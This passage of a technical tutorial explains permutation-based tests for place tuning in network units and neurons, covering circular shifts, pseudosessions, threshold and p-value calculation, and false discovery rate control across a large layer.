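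The conservative limit follows from a counting argument. A shift qualifies if its score ranks in the top M among the scores within N steps of it. Any N + 1 consecutive shifts all lie within N steps of each other. If more than M of them qualified, the lowest-scoring of those would have at least M others nearby that score as high or higher, so it could not qualify. At most M of the N + 1 shifts can therefore qualify. If the activity is stationary and independent of the positions, every shift is equally likely to qualify, so the probability that the unshifted score does is at most M/(N + 1).

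Harris tried the test on pairs of two-state series that switched at random over 300 steps. With N = 19, the conservative version rejected independence in 10 of 1,000 simulations of unrelated series and 869 of 1,000 simulations of related series. The approximate version, which uses α(2N + 1), has about twice the power of the conservative one. It becomes valid as N grows but can produce too many false positives when N is small.

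For the drifting unit, sliding the activations along the rising trend adds a constant to the activity in every bin, so the score changes steadily across the range of shifts. With N = 100, the real score ranks 101st of 201, and the unit fails the test as it should. The linear shift does not solve the problem of the common starting corner, because any shift shorter than an episode still breaks the timing that the activity and the path share.

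Screening a large layer requires small p-values, and the conservative test can't give one below 1/(N + 1). A p-value of 0.001 requires N = 999, which discards 1,998 steps. That is too much to lose from many animal recordings, but only about 2% of a simulation of 100,000 steps. Very small shifts are a problem here too, because one of them may raise a place unit's score slightly by luck. The researcher can avoid this by using only every 50th or 100th shift, since the proof still holds for evenly spaced shifts, but this discards more data.

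### Trajectories from other sessions

The session permutation method (Harris's abstract calls it "session perturbation") needs no stationarity, but it does need several recordings made under the same conditions.

1. Record the unit in several sessions of equal length, each with its own trajectory.
2. Score each session and add up the scores.
3. Reassign the trajectories among the sessions at random, so that activity from one session goes with the path from another, and add up the new scores.
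4. Repeat with other assignments and rank the real total among the results.

Each activation stays at its original time within the session, so a trend common to all sessions affects the real and reassigned data equally. Five sessions allow 120 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008. Ten sessions allow more than 3.6 million assignments. When Harris simulated unrelated signals, the p-values were evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be.

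Neuroscientists often cannot find the same neurons in every session. The method then shows only that the recorded population as a whole is related to behaviour. If the recordings deteriorate across sessions while the animal also performs worse, the two will appear related even if they are not. With a frozen network, the researcher records the same units every time, and the order of the sessions makes no difference.

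### Randomly generated pseudosessions

If the researcher generates the agent's path with a known random rule, a single recording is enough, because the researcher can use the same rule to generate new trajectories as pseudosessions.

1. Record the unit's activity while the network processes one generated trajectory.
2. Generate another trajectory of the same length by the same rule, including the rule for choosing the starting point.
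3. Pair the new trajectory with the original activity, build a new rate map and score it.
4. Repeat, for example 1,000 times, and rank the real score among the results.

If the unit's activity is independent of the path, the real trajectory is another draw from the rule. The method needs no assumption about the activity, which can drift, switch on halfway through or follow a clock. It is valid for any score, and a poor score can only make the test miss tuned units. Harris found the method reliable whether or not there was a real relation.

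Comparing the real score with pseudosession scores gives the correct result in both earlier examples. If the rule always sends the agent from west to east at the same speed, the drifting unit scores 0.25 bits in every pseudosession, so its real score does not stand out. If the rule starts every episode in the same corner, the time-tracking unit also has a field there in every pseudosession.

An experimenter cannot draw a freely moving rat's path from a known distribution, and recording the same neurons in many sessions takes days or weeks. With a network, a researcher can generate and run as many new trajectories as needed. Session permutation requires only a few extra runs, and pseudosessions take even less computation because the network does not have to process the new trajectories. If the paths come from tracked animals and there is no rule for generating them, the researcher can still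 use session permutation.

### Agents that choose their own path

Pseudosessions require that the network does not influence where the agent goes. This holds when a simulated agent forages at random and the network only processes what the agent sees, as in the study by Luo and colleagues. In many navigation tasks, however, the network controls the agent's movement. A unit that triggers left turns will be active before the agent moves left, so its activity is related to the path even if it receives no information about location. A new random trajectory does not preserve this relation, so the unit may pass the test for spatial tuning.

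Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, address the same problem in experiments where the stimuli depend on the subject's earlier responses. Their method keeps the responses and rewards as recorded and redraws only the variables that the equipment randomised, using probabilities that take into account everything that happened before and after each one.

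One of their examples asks whether a subject can see a stimulus that appears on the left or the right. In a "left block" the stimulus is on the left with probability 0.8. A matching choice earns a reward with probability 0.8, and a non-matching choice earns one with probability 0.2. Suppose the subject chose left in a left block and received a reward. The weight for a left stimulus is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the weight for a right stimulus is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the test redraws the stimulus on the left with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. Without a reward, both weights are 0.16, so the probability is 0.5.

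The test gave a false positive in 41 of 1,000 simulations of a subject that could not see the stimulus but learned from rewards. When the subject did use the stimulus, the test detected this in 948 of 1,000 simulations. Harris and Miller also tried redrawing each stimulus from past events alone. This worked when the score compared each stimulus with the choice on the same trial, but it gave 303 false positives in 1,000 simulations when the score used the choice on the next trial. These errors arose because the stimulus affects the reward, which the subject notices before choosing again, and the redrawn stimuli did not fit the rewards that followed.

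The method needs enough randomness in the task. If matching choices are always rewarded and other choices never are, the choices and rewards determine every stimulus, and each redraw reproduces the original sequence. The same problem arises when a navigating agent's starting point and actions fully determine its path, because keeping the actions fixed leaves nothing to redraw. Random starting points or occasional random slips in movement may help, but the researcher has to work out the correct probabilities for each task.

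A simpler option is to stop the network from steering and move the agent along trajectories generated in advance, which makes pseudosessions valid again. However, a unit may behave differently on an imposed path than on one the network has chosen, so the result applies to the passive condition.

### Heading and other variables correlated with position

None of these tests can identify which aspect of the trajectory a unit responds to. Suppose an agent tends to circle an arena, so that it faces east 80 per cent of the time in the southern half and 20 per cent in the northern half. A unit has an activation of 4 when the agent faces east and 0 otherwise, wherever the agent is. Its average activation is 3.2 in the south and 0.8 in the north, which gives a spatial information score of 0.28 bits. Circular shifts bring both averages close to 2 and the score close to zero, so the unit passes the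 test and is counted as a place unit.

A pseudosession does not help, because it replaces the headings along with the positions. The same error occurs in recordings from the anterior thalamus and retrosplenial cortex, where many neurons respond to head direction or nearby boundaries and conventional place-field tests misclassify some of them as place cells.

The reverse confusion also occurs, as with the place cells that seemed tuned to egocentric bearing. In *Investigating Egocentric Tuning in Hippocampal CA1 Neurons*, Carpenter, Blackstad and colleagues (2024) also applied the established procedures to simulated cells and found a high false positive rate, so they used shuffled data that kept the correlation between the animal's direction and its position. The error rate in such simulations varies with cell type, firing field size, noise and the animal's behaviour in the session, so subtracting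 a fixed percentage from a count of tuned cells would not correct the count.

*Heading direction with respect to a reference point modulates place-cell activity* used shuffles that can break this correlation. One shifted head direction in time relative to location and firing. Another randomly reordered the head directions 1,000 times while leaving the positions and firing rates in place. Under the second shuffle, 46 per cent of the neurons modulated by head direction and 56 per cent of those modulated by heading relative to a reference point were significantly tuned. Both shuffles separate head direction from position as well as from firing, so they can allow the same kind of false positive. The study did check separately whether biased behaviour explained the tuning.

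For a position test, the equivalent fix is to shuffle positions only among samples with the same heading. In the circling example, 80 per cent of the east-facing samples remain in the south after this shuffle. The heading unit's shuffled scores therefore stay around 0.28 bits, so the unit no longer passes. Like any position shuffle, though, it is safe only when the samples are independent.

Harris outlines an approximate test for autocorrelated series, which requires several sessions. For each pair of sessions, the researcher fits the unit's activity in one session linearly to the headings from both sessions and subtracts the fit. The researcher then tests whether the remaining activity correlates better with the positions from its own session than with those from the other session. If position adds nothing beyond heading, the difference between the two correlations averages zero, which a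 t-test across sessions can check as long as the distribution of differences is roughly symmetric. Giving each heading bin its own term in the fit allows for heading tuning curves of any shape, down to the width of the bins.

In a simulation, the researcher can also remove the correlation between heading and position before recording. For a feed-forward network, the researcher can place the agent at every location and turn it through the same set of headings, so that heading carries no information about position. If a recurrent network needs a continuous path, the researcher can instead choose a movement rule that takes the agent through each bin in many directions, then measure how much correlation remains.

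## Turning shuffled scores into thresholds and p-values

After a valid shuffle, the researcher has one real score and a list of shuffled scores for each unit. The researcher must then choose how high the real score has to rank among the shuffled scores for the unit to count as a place unit.

### Percentile thresholds and the p-value formula

A percentile threshold comes directly from the list. Sort 1,000 shuffled scores from highest to lowest, and the 50th is roughly the 95th percentile. A unit passes if its real score is higher. This is the same as requiring a p-value of at most 0.05, where

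p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

If b of the B shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the unit's p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). With 1,000 shuffles, a unit that beats the 50th-highest shuffled score has a b of at most 49, so its p-value is at most 50/1,001, just under 0.05. The p-value is more informative than a pass or fail because it also ranks the units that pass.

The formula adds 1 to both numbers because the real alignment is one of the possible alignments. If the unit is untuned and the shuffle is valid, the real score is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks. It therefore comes first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is also the lowest possible value of p. In the twelve-step example, three of the 11 non-zero shifts scored as high as the real data, so p is (1 + 3)/(1 + 11), or 0.33.

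Many analyses divide b by B instead, which gives a p-value of zero whenever the real score is higher than every shuffled score. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show why this is wrong even though b/B is an unbiased estimate of the chance of a score that high. With few shuffles, the estimate is sometimes too low, which lets extra untuned units pass. For a p-value cutoff α, the true false positive rate is (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down.

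| Shuffles | True rate at a cutoff of 0.05 | At 0.01 | At 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.11% |

The error is small for a single test at 0.05, but it matters when there are thousands of tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect. No correction for multiple testing can remove them, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

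Percentile functions can introduce the same error. By default, the Python library NumPy places the 99th percentile of 100 scores just above the second highest. About 2 per cent of untuned units exceed that value. Counting b and using the formula avoids this error.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) lists conditions for the formula to be exact, including that every draw gives a different arrangement and none repeats the original. If draws can repeat each other and the original, the formula's p-value is slightly too high. Phipson and Smyth give an example with two groups of five, which can be formed in 252 ways. When none of 100 random permutations reaches the observed value, the formula gives 0.0099, while the exact p-value is 0.0080. In a position shuffle of a long recording, repeats are so rare that the difference is negligible.

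### How the number of shuffles affects the threshold

The corrected formula is valid with any number of shuffles, but a threshold estimated from only a few is noisy. Suppose an untuned unit's shuffled scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05 bits, so the true 99th percentile is 0.23 bits. The table shows the range in which the estimated threshold falls in nine out of ten repeats of the shuffling, and the resulting false positive rate for this unit.

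| Shuffles | Score the unit must beat | Threshold (bits) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Highest | 0.18 to 0.38 | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 0.21 to 0.26 | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 0.22 to 0.24 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With 100 shuffles, the average false positive rate over many units is still about 1 per cent, since some thresholds are too low and others too high. But the result for any one unit depends partly on the random seed. A unit whose true p-value is 0.005 should pass at the 99th percentile, but its score exceeds all 100 shuffled scores only 61 per cent of the time. Two researchers who shuffled the same data with different seeds would disagree about that unit nearly half the time.

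The 95th percentile is easier to estimate because more scores lie above it. Even so, if a unit must beat the fifth highest of 100 shuffled scores, its false positive rate can range from about 2 to 9 per cent. *A local measure of symmetry and orientation for individual spikes* used the 95th percentile of 100 shuffles to classify grid cells. *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats* also used the 95th percentile of 100 shuffles, but required a cell to pass in two separate sessions. A cell that passes once because its threshold happened to be low is unlikely to have such a low threshold in the second session.

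Using the highest of many noisy thresholds makes a test stricter than its nominal level. *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models*, which studied artificial units, computed a cutoff for each of 200 simulation runs as the 95th percentile of 500 shuffled grid scores, then used the highest cutoff. If the null distribution were the same in every run, the highest cutoff would typically lie near the true 97th percentile. Differences between the runs would raise it further.

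### Thresholds for each unit and thresholds pooled over all units

A researcher can compute a threshold from each unit's own shuffled scores, or pool the shuffled scores of all units and take one percentile of the pool. A pooled threshold has much less random error, because 100 units with 1,000 shuffles each provide 100,000 scores. But pooling assumes that all units have the same null distribution.

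Suppose we screen 1,000 untuned units. For half of them, the 95th percentile of each unit's shuffled scores is 0.2 bits. For the other half it is 0.6 bits, perhaps because those units are active less often. If each unit's shuffled scores follow an exponential distribution, the 95th percentile of the pooled scores is about 0.46 bits.

| | Low-scoring half | High-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| Own 95th percentile | 0.2 bits | 0.6 bits |
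| False positives with own thresholds | 25 of 500 | 25 of 500 |
| False positives with the pooled threshold | 0.5 of 500 | 49.5 of 500 |

Both methods give 50 false positives in total, but with the pooled threshold 99 per cent of them are in the high-scoring half. Whatever the shape of the score distributions, if one half almost never reaches the pooled cutoff, nearly all of the top 5 per cent of scores come from the other half, so about 10 per cent of that half's units pass.

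The pooled threshold also misses tuned units in the low-scoring half. A unit there with a real score of 0.4 bits fails even though it is far above its own chance level. If many units in that half are tuned, the overall false positive rate is also no longer 5 per cent. For example, if 400 units in that half are tuned, about 50 of the remaining 600 untuned units pass, or 8 per cent.

Diehl, Hon and colleagues (2017), in *Grid and Nongrid Cells in Medial Entorhinal Cortex Represent Spatial Location*, objected to pooled thresholds because pooling ignores the relation between a cell's firing rate and its spatial information. They cite 14 earlier studies of the entorhinal cortex that pooled the shuffled scores of all cells. They recorded 345 cells in seven rats and shuffled each cell's data separately. A cell counted as spatial if both its spatial information and the correlation between its maps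 from the two halves of the session exceeded the 95th percentile of its own shuffled values. About 95 per cent of the cells passed, including many that a pooled threshold would have classed as non-spatial.

However, a per-unit threshold can accept very weak tuning. A cell that fires often has a precise rate map and a low chance level, so a small but consistent preference for some locations is enough to pass. A fixed cutoff is stricter with such cells, but published cutoffs for the standard grid score range from 0 to 0.75, according to *A local measure of symmetry and orientation for individual spikes*. The paper also notes that stray spikes outside the firing fields, which may come from the recording method, can push a real grid cell below a fixed cutoff.

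Pooled thresholds are still in use. *Convergence of location, direction, and theta in the rat anteroventral thalamic nucleus* pooled 10,000 circular shifts per cell and used the 99th percentile as its cutoff for head-direction tuning. It chose a high percentile because its measure of directional tuning responds to even a slight preference for one direction.

In a study of Alzheimer's disease, *Impaired spatial coding and neuronal hyperactivity in the medial entorhinal cortex*, Rodriguez, Aoun and colleagues (2026) compared aged mice carrying a mutated human gene for the amyloid precursor protein (APP knock-in mice) with healthy mice of the same age. They tracked 226 neurons over four sessions. To set the thresholds, they shifted the spikes of each of the healthy mice's 115 neurons from the first session 1,000 times, which gave about 115,000 shuffled scores for each type of tuning.

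| Cell type | Percentile | Cutoff | Neurons that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 95th | 0.468 | 34 of 226 |
| Border | 95th | 0.547 | 31 of 226 |
| Head direction | 99th | 0.250 | 16 of 226 |

A neuron needed to exceed the cutoff in only one of the four sessions, so an untuned neuron had four chances to pass. The same cutoffs applied to both groups of mice and all four sessions, which is a fair comparison only if chance scores were similar throughout. A researcher who applies a cutoff from one network layer or training stage to another makes the same assumption.

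Rodriguez and colleagues classed neurons as spatial or non-spatial using the 90th percentile of pooled spatial information scores. In healthy mice, 38 of the 115 neurons (33 per cent) passed. This is far below the 95 per cent that Diehl and colleagues found, even though Rodriguez and colleagues used a lower percentile and gave each neuron four chances to pass. Diehl and colleagues would expect pooling to lower the share, but the studies also differ in species, age and recording conditions, so the gap does not measure the effect of pooling alone.

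The highest scores in a pooled collection can come from very few neurons. Before setting the spatial information cutoff, Rodriguez and colleagues discarded 962 shuffled scores above 2 bits per spike, 640 from one recording and 322 from another. Discarding them changed the 90th percentile only slightly. If they had kept these scores and used the 99th percentile, the cutoff would have been the 1,150th-highest score, and the two recordings would have supplied 962 of the 1,150 highest scores.

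Discarding high shuffled scores also lowers the threshold. For head direction, Rodriguez and colleagues removed 529 shuffled scores above 0.99 as spurious and then took the 99th percentile of the rest. About 1.5 per cent of the original 115,000 shuffled scores lie above that threshold, rather than 1 per cent. Removing implausible scores is fair if researchers apply the same rule to the real scores. Otherwise an untuned unit can pass with a score that they would have removed from the null distribution.

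### The limited number of circular shifts

More shuffles give finer p-values only if they produce new arrangements of the data. A recording of T steps has T − 1 distinct non-zero circular shifts, or fewer if the researcher excludes the shortest ones.

*INTENSE* reached this limit in every session. Its software was set to draw 10,000 shifts for the main test but used only every fifth sample of the ten-minute recordings. That left 2,369 distinct shifts in some sessions and about 3,570 in the others, so the software capped the draws at those numbers. The smallest possible p-value from 2,369 shifts is 1/2,370, or about 0.0004.

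Drawing 10,000 shifts anyway would have used each one about four times. An untuned unit has a 1 in 2,370 chance that its real alignment scores highest, but a unit that beat all 10,000 draws would be given a p-value of 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, which is about four times too small.

Neighbouring shifts also produce almost the same scores, because in those sessions they differ by about a quarter of a second, while the calcium signal takes about two seconds to fade. A ten-minute recording contains 300 two-second stretches, so the 2,369 shifts provide closer to 300 independent comparisons than 2,369.

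Redundancy among neighbouring shifts makes small p-values unstable. Suppose one shift matches the path well by chance and scores higher than the real data. About eight neighbouring shifts will score higher too, raising p from 0.0004 to 0.004 (9/2,370). Using every available shift does not help, because the recording contains only a few hundred separate opportunities for a chance match.

A simulation can run for longer to provide more shifts. A recording of 100,000 steps has 99,999 non-zero shifts, and if the activity stays correlated with itself for 50 steps, it contains about 2,000 nearly independent stretches. Pseudosessions are not limited by the recording's length, because each newly generated trajectory is an independent draw. The number of independent draws matters for a large layer, where controlling false discoveries may require p-values far below 0.001.

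Computing the score at every shift also takes less computation than it seems. *INTENSE* uses the fast Fourier transform, which can calculate a sum of products for all circular shifts at once. In the software's synthetic benchmark, this made the test of one neuron against one variable 130 to 220 times faster. The same method works for rate maps. For each bin, the researcher marks the time steps when the agent was there with a 1 and all others with a 0, then uses the transform to get the unit's total activation in that bin at every shift. Dividing by the number of steps in the bin gives the averages for all T rate maps, so the researcher doesn't need to choose shifts at random.

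### Z-scores and skewed null distributions

A z-score measures how far the real score is above the shuffled mean, in standard deviations of the shuffled scores:

z = (observed score − shuffled mean) / shuffled standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation of the shuffled scores are fairly stable even with 100 shuffles, and z can still distinguish between units whose scores all exceed every shuffled score. Converting z to a p-value requires an assumption about the shape of the null distribution. For its conventional place-cell screen, *INTENSE* uses a cutoff of 3 rather than the 4 used in an earlier analysis of the same recordings. The reason is that 0.13 per cent of a normal distribution lies above 3, which is close to the software's p-value threshold of 0.001.

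Shuffled information scores cannot fall below zero and have a long upper tail, so they do not follow a normal distribution. For an untuned unit with many independent samples, spatial information approximately follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent normal values. The number of values in the sum is one less than the number of bins. Smoothing makes neighbouring bins similar, which reduces the effective number of bins and makes the distribution more skewed.

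| Effective number of bins | Share of untuned units with z above 3 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8% |
| 9 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.35% |
| Normal distribution | 0.13% |

With nine effective bins, almost eight times as many untuned units exceed a z of 3 as would under a normal distribution. The gap widens at higher thresholds. With three effective bins, 0.67 per cent of untuned units exceed a z of 4, compared with 0.003 per cent under a normal distribution. Scores for sparse units can be even more skewed than in these examples, because a few active steps that fall in the same bin produce a very high score.

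This matters more when few units pass. About 27 per cent of neuron-sessions passed the conventional screen. Skew alone would let through only 1 or 2 per cent, so it cannot explain the overall count. But if only 15 units passed in a layer of 1,000, skew could explain most of them.

Z-scores also allow a compromise between pooled and per-unit thresholds. The researcher converts each shuffled score to a z-score using the mean and standard deviation of that unit's shuffled scores, pools the z-scores across all units, and uses a percentile of the pooled z-scores as the threshold. This removes differences between units in the level and spread of chance scores, and it does not assume a normal distribution. The threshold is still wrong for units whose null distributions are more skewed than the rest.

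### Fitting a curve to the shuffled scores

Another way to get small p-values from a limited number of shuffles is to fit a smooth curve to the shuffled scores and read off the area beyond the real score. *INTENSE* fits a zero-inflated gamma distribution, which has two parts. One is the share π of shuffled scores that are effectively zero. The other is a gamma distribution, a flexible family of skewed curves that includes the chi-squared, fitted to the remaining scores. The p-value is

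p = (1 − π) × [1 − F(observed score)]

where F is the share of the fitted gamma distribution below a given value. Suppose 30 per cent of the shuffled scores are zero and the rest fit an exponential curve, the simplest gamma distribution, with a mean of 0.01 bits. A real score of 0.08 bits then has a p-value of 0.7 × e⁻⁸, or about 0.0002. The separate share for zeros is there because *INTENSE* estimates mutual information by a method that often returns exactly zero for unrelated signals. Spatial information from a rate map is rarely exactly zero, so for most units only the gamma part would matter.

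*INTENSE* fits this curve only in the second part of its two-stage test, to neurons that have already beaten all 100 shifts in the first. By the formula, an untuned neuron has a 1 in 101 chance of getting that far. The second stage adds up to 10,000 further shifts and accepts the neuron if it meets three conditions:

- The fitted p-value is below 0.001.
- At most four shuffled scores are as high as the real one.
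- The real score is more than 0.04 bits above the shuffled mean.

The first stage greatly reduces computation but slightly lowers statistical power. A neuron whose true p-value is 0.001 scores higher than all 100 shifts about 90 per cent of the time, so this stage rejects about one in ten of these borderline neurons. Clearly tuned neurons almost always pass.

The limit of four shuffled scores guards against a bad fit. If the gamma curve drops off too quickly, it can give a tiny p-value to a score that several shuffles reached. With 10,000 shifts, the limit corresponds to a p-value of 5/10,001, or 0.0005, which is stricter than the fitted threshold. With 2,369 shifts, it corresponds to 5/2,370, or 0.002, which is looser. In the sessions that *INTENSE* analysed, a neuron could therefore pass the rank check with a p-value twice the intended threshold, so the final decision depended on the fitted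 curve.

*INTENSE* checked the gamma model's fit at the value that 1 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded. For mutual information, the model estimated that 1.1 per cent would exceed it (the median over all neuron-variable pairs). For the absolute value of a linear correlation, it estimated 2.7 per cent, which would have made the test too strict. A researcher who uses the gamma model with a different score therefore needs to check the fit again. A good fit at 1 per cent is also weak evidence about p-values of 0.0001, because a recording with 2,369 shifts has no data at that level to compare with the curve.

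A gamma distribution fitted to all the scores mostly reflects the bulk of them, although only the upper tail matters for the p-value. Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues (2026), in *permApprox*, improve on a method from 2009 that fits only the tail. The researcher picks a value u that a small share of the shuffled scores exceed and fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the amounts by which they exceed it. For a real score that is y above u, the p-value is

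p = (k / B) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where k is the number of shuffled scores above u, σ sets the width of the tail and ξ its shape. When ξ is zero, the second factor becomes e^(−y/σ).

If ξ is negative, the fitted curve ends at u − σ/ξ, and any score beyond that point gets a p-value of zero. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 shuffled scores exceed u = 0.10 bits, and the fit gives σ = 0.02 and ξ = −0.2. The curve then ends at 0.20 bits. A real score of 0.18 bits has a p-value of 0.05 × 0.2⁵, or 0.000016, but a score of 0.22 bits has a p-value of zero. The fit therefore reintroduces the error that Phipson and Smyth warned about, and it does so for the units with the strongest evidence of tuning.

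Peschel and colleagues avoid this by requiring the fitted curve to extend past the real score by a small margin. Every p-value is then above zero, though for very high scores it depends partly on the margin. Too small a margin can make the calculation numerically unstable, and too large a margin makes the p-values too high. Their simulations used standard two-sample tests rather than circular shifts. With circular shifts, 50 scores above u may come from only six or seven separate coincidences, each counted at several neighbouring shifts. The fitted tail is then much less certain than one fitted to 50 independent scores.

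## Screening a whole layer: how false positives add up and how to control them

In a layer with thousands of units, even a low false positive rate produces a long list of false place units. If none of the 4,096 units in a layer is tuned, about 205 still exceed the 95th percentile of their own shuffled scores, and about 41 exceed the 99th.

Suppose instead that 400 of the units are tuned and the test detects 80 per cent of them. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, 320 tuned units pass, along with 185 of the 3,696 untuned ones. The researcher reports 505 place units, and 37 per cent of them are false. At the 99th percentile, only 37 untuned units pass. If the stricter threshold lowers power to 70 per cent, 280 tuned units pass, and 12 per cent of the 317 reported units are false.

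If only 40 units are tuned and the power is the same, 28 tuned and 41 untuned units pass at the 99th percentile, so 59 per cent of the units that pass are false positives.

### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the p-value cutoff by the number of tests. For a family-wise error rate of at most 5 per cent in a layer of 4,096 units, the cutoff is 0.05/4,096, or about 0.000012. On average, at most 0.05 untuned units then pass, and the probability that at least one passes cannot be higher than that average. This holds regardless of how the units are related.

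The drawback is low power. A unit with a p-value of 0.0001 fails, even though chance would produce, on average, fewer than one such unit in the whole layer.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that researchers often do not need such strict control. Strict control matters when a single error would overturn the conclusion, as when a researcher plans to switch off one particular unit and measure how well the agent still navigates. But when researchers screen many candidates, such as potential drugs, a few false leads do little harm if they make up a small share of the list. Counting place units is usually closer to the screening case.

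### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

1. Compute a p-value for each of the m units and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose the FDR to allow, q, for example 0.05.
3. Give the p-value at rank i a limit of i × q/m.
4. Find the largest rank k at which the p-value is no higher than its limit.
5. Accept the units at ranks 1 to k and reject the rest.

Here is the calculation for ten units at an FDR of 5 per cent.

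| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.050 | No |

The procedure accepts four units. An uncorrected cutoff of 0.05 accepts five, and Bonferroni, with a cutoff of 0.005, accepts two.

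Step 4 uses the largest qualifying rank, so a unit can pass even if its p-value is above its own limit. If the four smallest p-values were all 0.012, those at ranks 1 and 2 would exceed their limits of 0.005 and 0.010. All four units would still pass, because the p-value at rank 4 would be below its limit of 0.020.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated their procedure with a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. Nine outcomes had p-values below 0.05. Three were significant after Bonferroni correction, but the difference in deaths (p = 0.0095) was not. Four were significant under Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, including the difference in deaths, because the limit for the fourth-smallest p-value was 0.013.

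### Why the procedure controls the false discovery rate

In a layer of m units, at most a × m untuned units pass a p-value cutoff of a on average. If R units pass in total, am/R estimates the share of them that are false positives, and this estimate tends to be too high. In the layer with 400 tuned units, a cutoff of 0.05 gives 205/505, or 41 per cent. The true share is 37 per cent, and the estimate is higher because it treats every unit in the layer as untuned.

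Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their procedure finds the cutoff that accepts the most units while keeping this estimate, p × m/R, at or below q. If the cutoff p is the kth smallest p-value, then R = k, and the condition p × m/k ≤ q is equivalent to p ≤ kq/m.

The cutoff depends on the same data as the estimate, so this is not yet a proof. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) give a short argument for independent units in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*. For any one untuned unit, the other p-values determine k, the total number of units that pass if this one does. With those p-values fixed, the unit passes when its own p-value is at most kq/m, which happens with probability kq/m. It then makes up 1/k of the passing units, so on average it adds kq/m × 1/k = q/m to the false share. Summing over the m₀ untuned units gives an FDR of m₀q/m, which is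 at most q.

For the layer with 3,696 untuned units, the FDR is 4.5 per cent. If 250 of the 400 tuned units have small enough p-values to pass, the cutoff is about 0.0032 and about 12 untuned units also pass. The researcher finds 70 fewer tuned units than with the 95th percentile but reports about 173 fewer false positives.

The FDR guarantee applies to the average over many screens. In a comment published with Benjamini's *Discovering the false discovery rate* (2010), the statistician Ernst Wit warned that a list of r discoveries at an FDR of 5 per cent does not necessarily contain 0.05r errors, even on average for lists of that length. For example, if a layer has no tuned units, the procedure limits the probability that at least one unit passes to 5 per cent, but whenever any do pass, the whole list is wrong.

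### Estimating the share of untuned units

The actual FDR is m₀q/m, so the procedure is stricter than necessary when many units are tuned. If half the units are tuned, a nominal FDR of 5 per cent gives an actual FDR of 2.5 per cent. A researcher who knew the share of untuned units, π₀ = m₀/m, could replace q with q/π₀ and find more tuned units while keeping the actual FDR at q.

John Storey proposed a way to estimate this share in 2002. The p-values of untuned units spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of tuned units cluster near 0. Above some value λ, nearly all the p-values therefore come from untuned units, and

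estimated π₀ = (number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ)m)

In the layer with 400 tuned units, about 1,848 untuned units have p-values above 0.5. If 8 tuned units do too, the estimated share of untuned units is 1,856/(0.5 × 4,096), or 0.906, compared with a true share of 0.902. Dividing q by this estimate would raise it only from 0.050 to 0.055, so the gain is small when most units are untuned.

According to *Estimating the Proportion of True Null Hypotheses for Multiple Comparisons*, the choice of λ trades bias against variance. A low λ includes more tuned units and makes the estimated proportion of untuned units too high, while a high λ leaves few p-values to count and makes the estimate more variable. For 4,096 independent untuned units, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.016 at λ = 0.5 and about 0.07 at λ = 0.95.

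With few units, the estimate is unreliable. In the ten-unit example, two p-values are above 0.5, so the estimated share is 2/(0.5 × 10), or 0.4. That raises q to 0.125, and six units pass, including one with a p-value of 0.060. If the p-value of 0.40 had been 0.55 instead, the estimate would be 0.6 and only five units would pass.

Benjamini stresses that the original guarantee no longer holds when an estimate replaces the full number of tests. Later versions adjust the estimate to restore the guarantee, and he considers these adjustments crucial when tests are correlated or almost all null hypotheses are true. A layer with few place units may well meet both conditions, so the original procedure is the safer default.

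Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, used the estimated proportion of true nulls to give each test a q-value, the lowest FDR at which that test would still pass. Without that estimate, if m tests are ranked from smallest p-value to largest, the q-value at rank i is the smallest value of p-value × m/rank at that rank or any later one. In the ten-unit example, the fourth unit has a q-value of 0.03 and the fifth 0.06. Reporting q-values lets readers apply their own FDR threshold.

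### Which units to count

The number m has to include every unit the researcher tested, even those eliminated by a quick preliminary test. Suppose a researcher tests a layer of 4,096 untuned units with 100 shuffles each and keeps only the units that beat all their shuffles. About 41 remain, nearly all with p-values below 0.05. If the researcher then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with m = 41, the procedure accepts all or almost all of them. *INTENSE* offers several corrections across the pairs that reach the second stage of its test. It did not use them for its reported results, and a user who does should check that m also includes the pairs rejected in the first stage.

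Leaving units out is safe if the reason has nothing to do with position. A unit whose activation never changes has the same score after every shuffle, so its p-value is 1 and it cannot pass the test. If 500 of the 4,096 units are like this, removing them before the test raises every p-value limit by 14 per cent.

### How many shuffles a large layer needs

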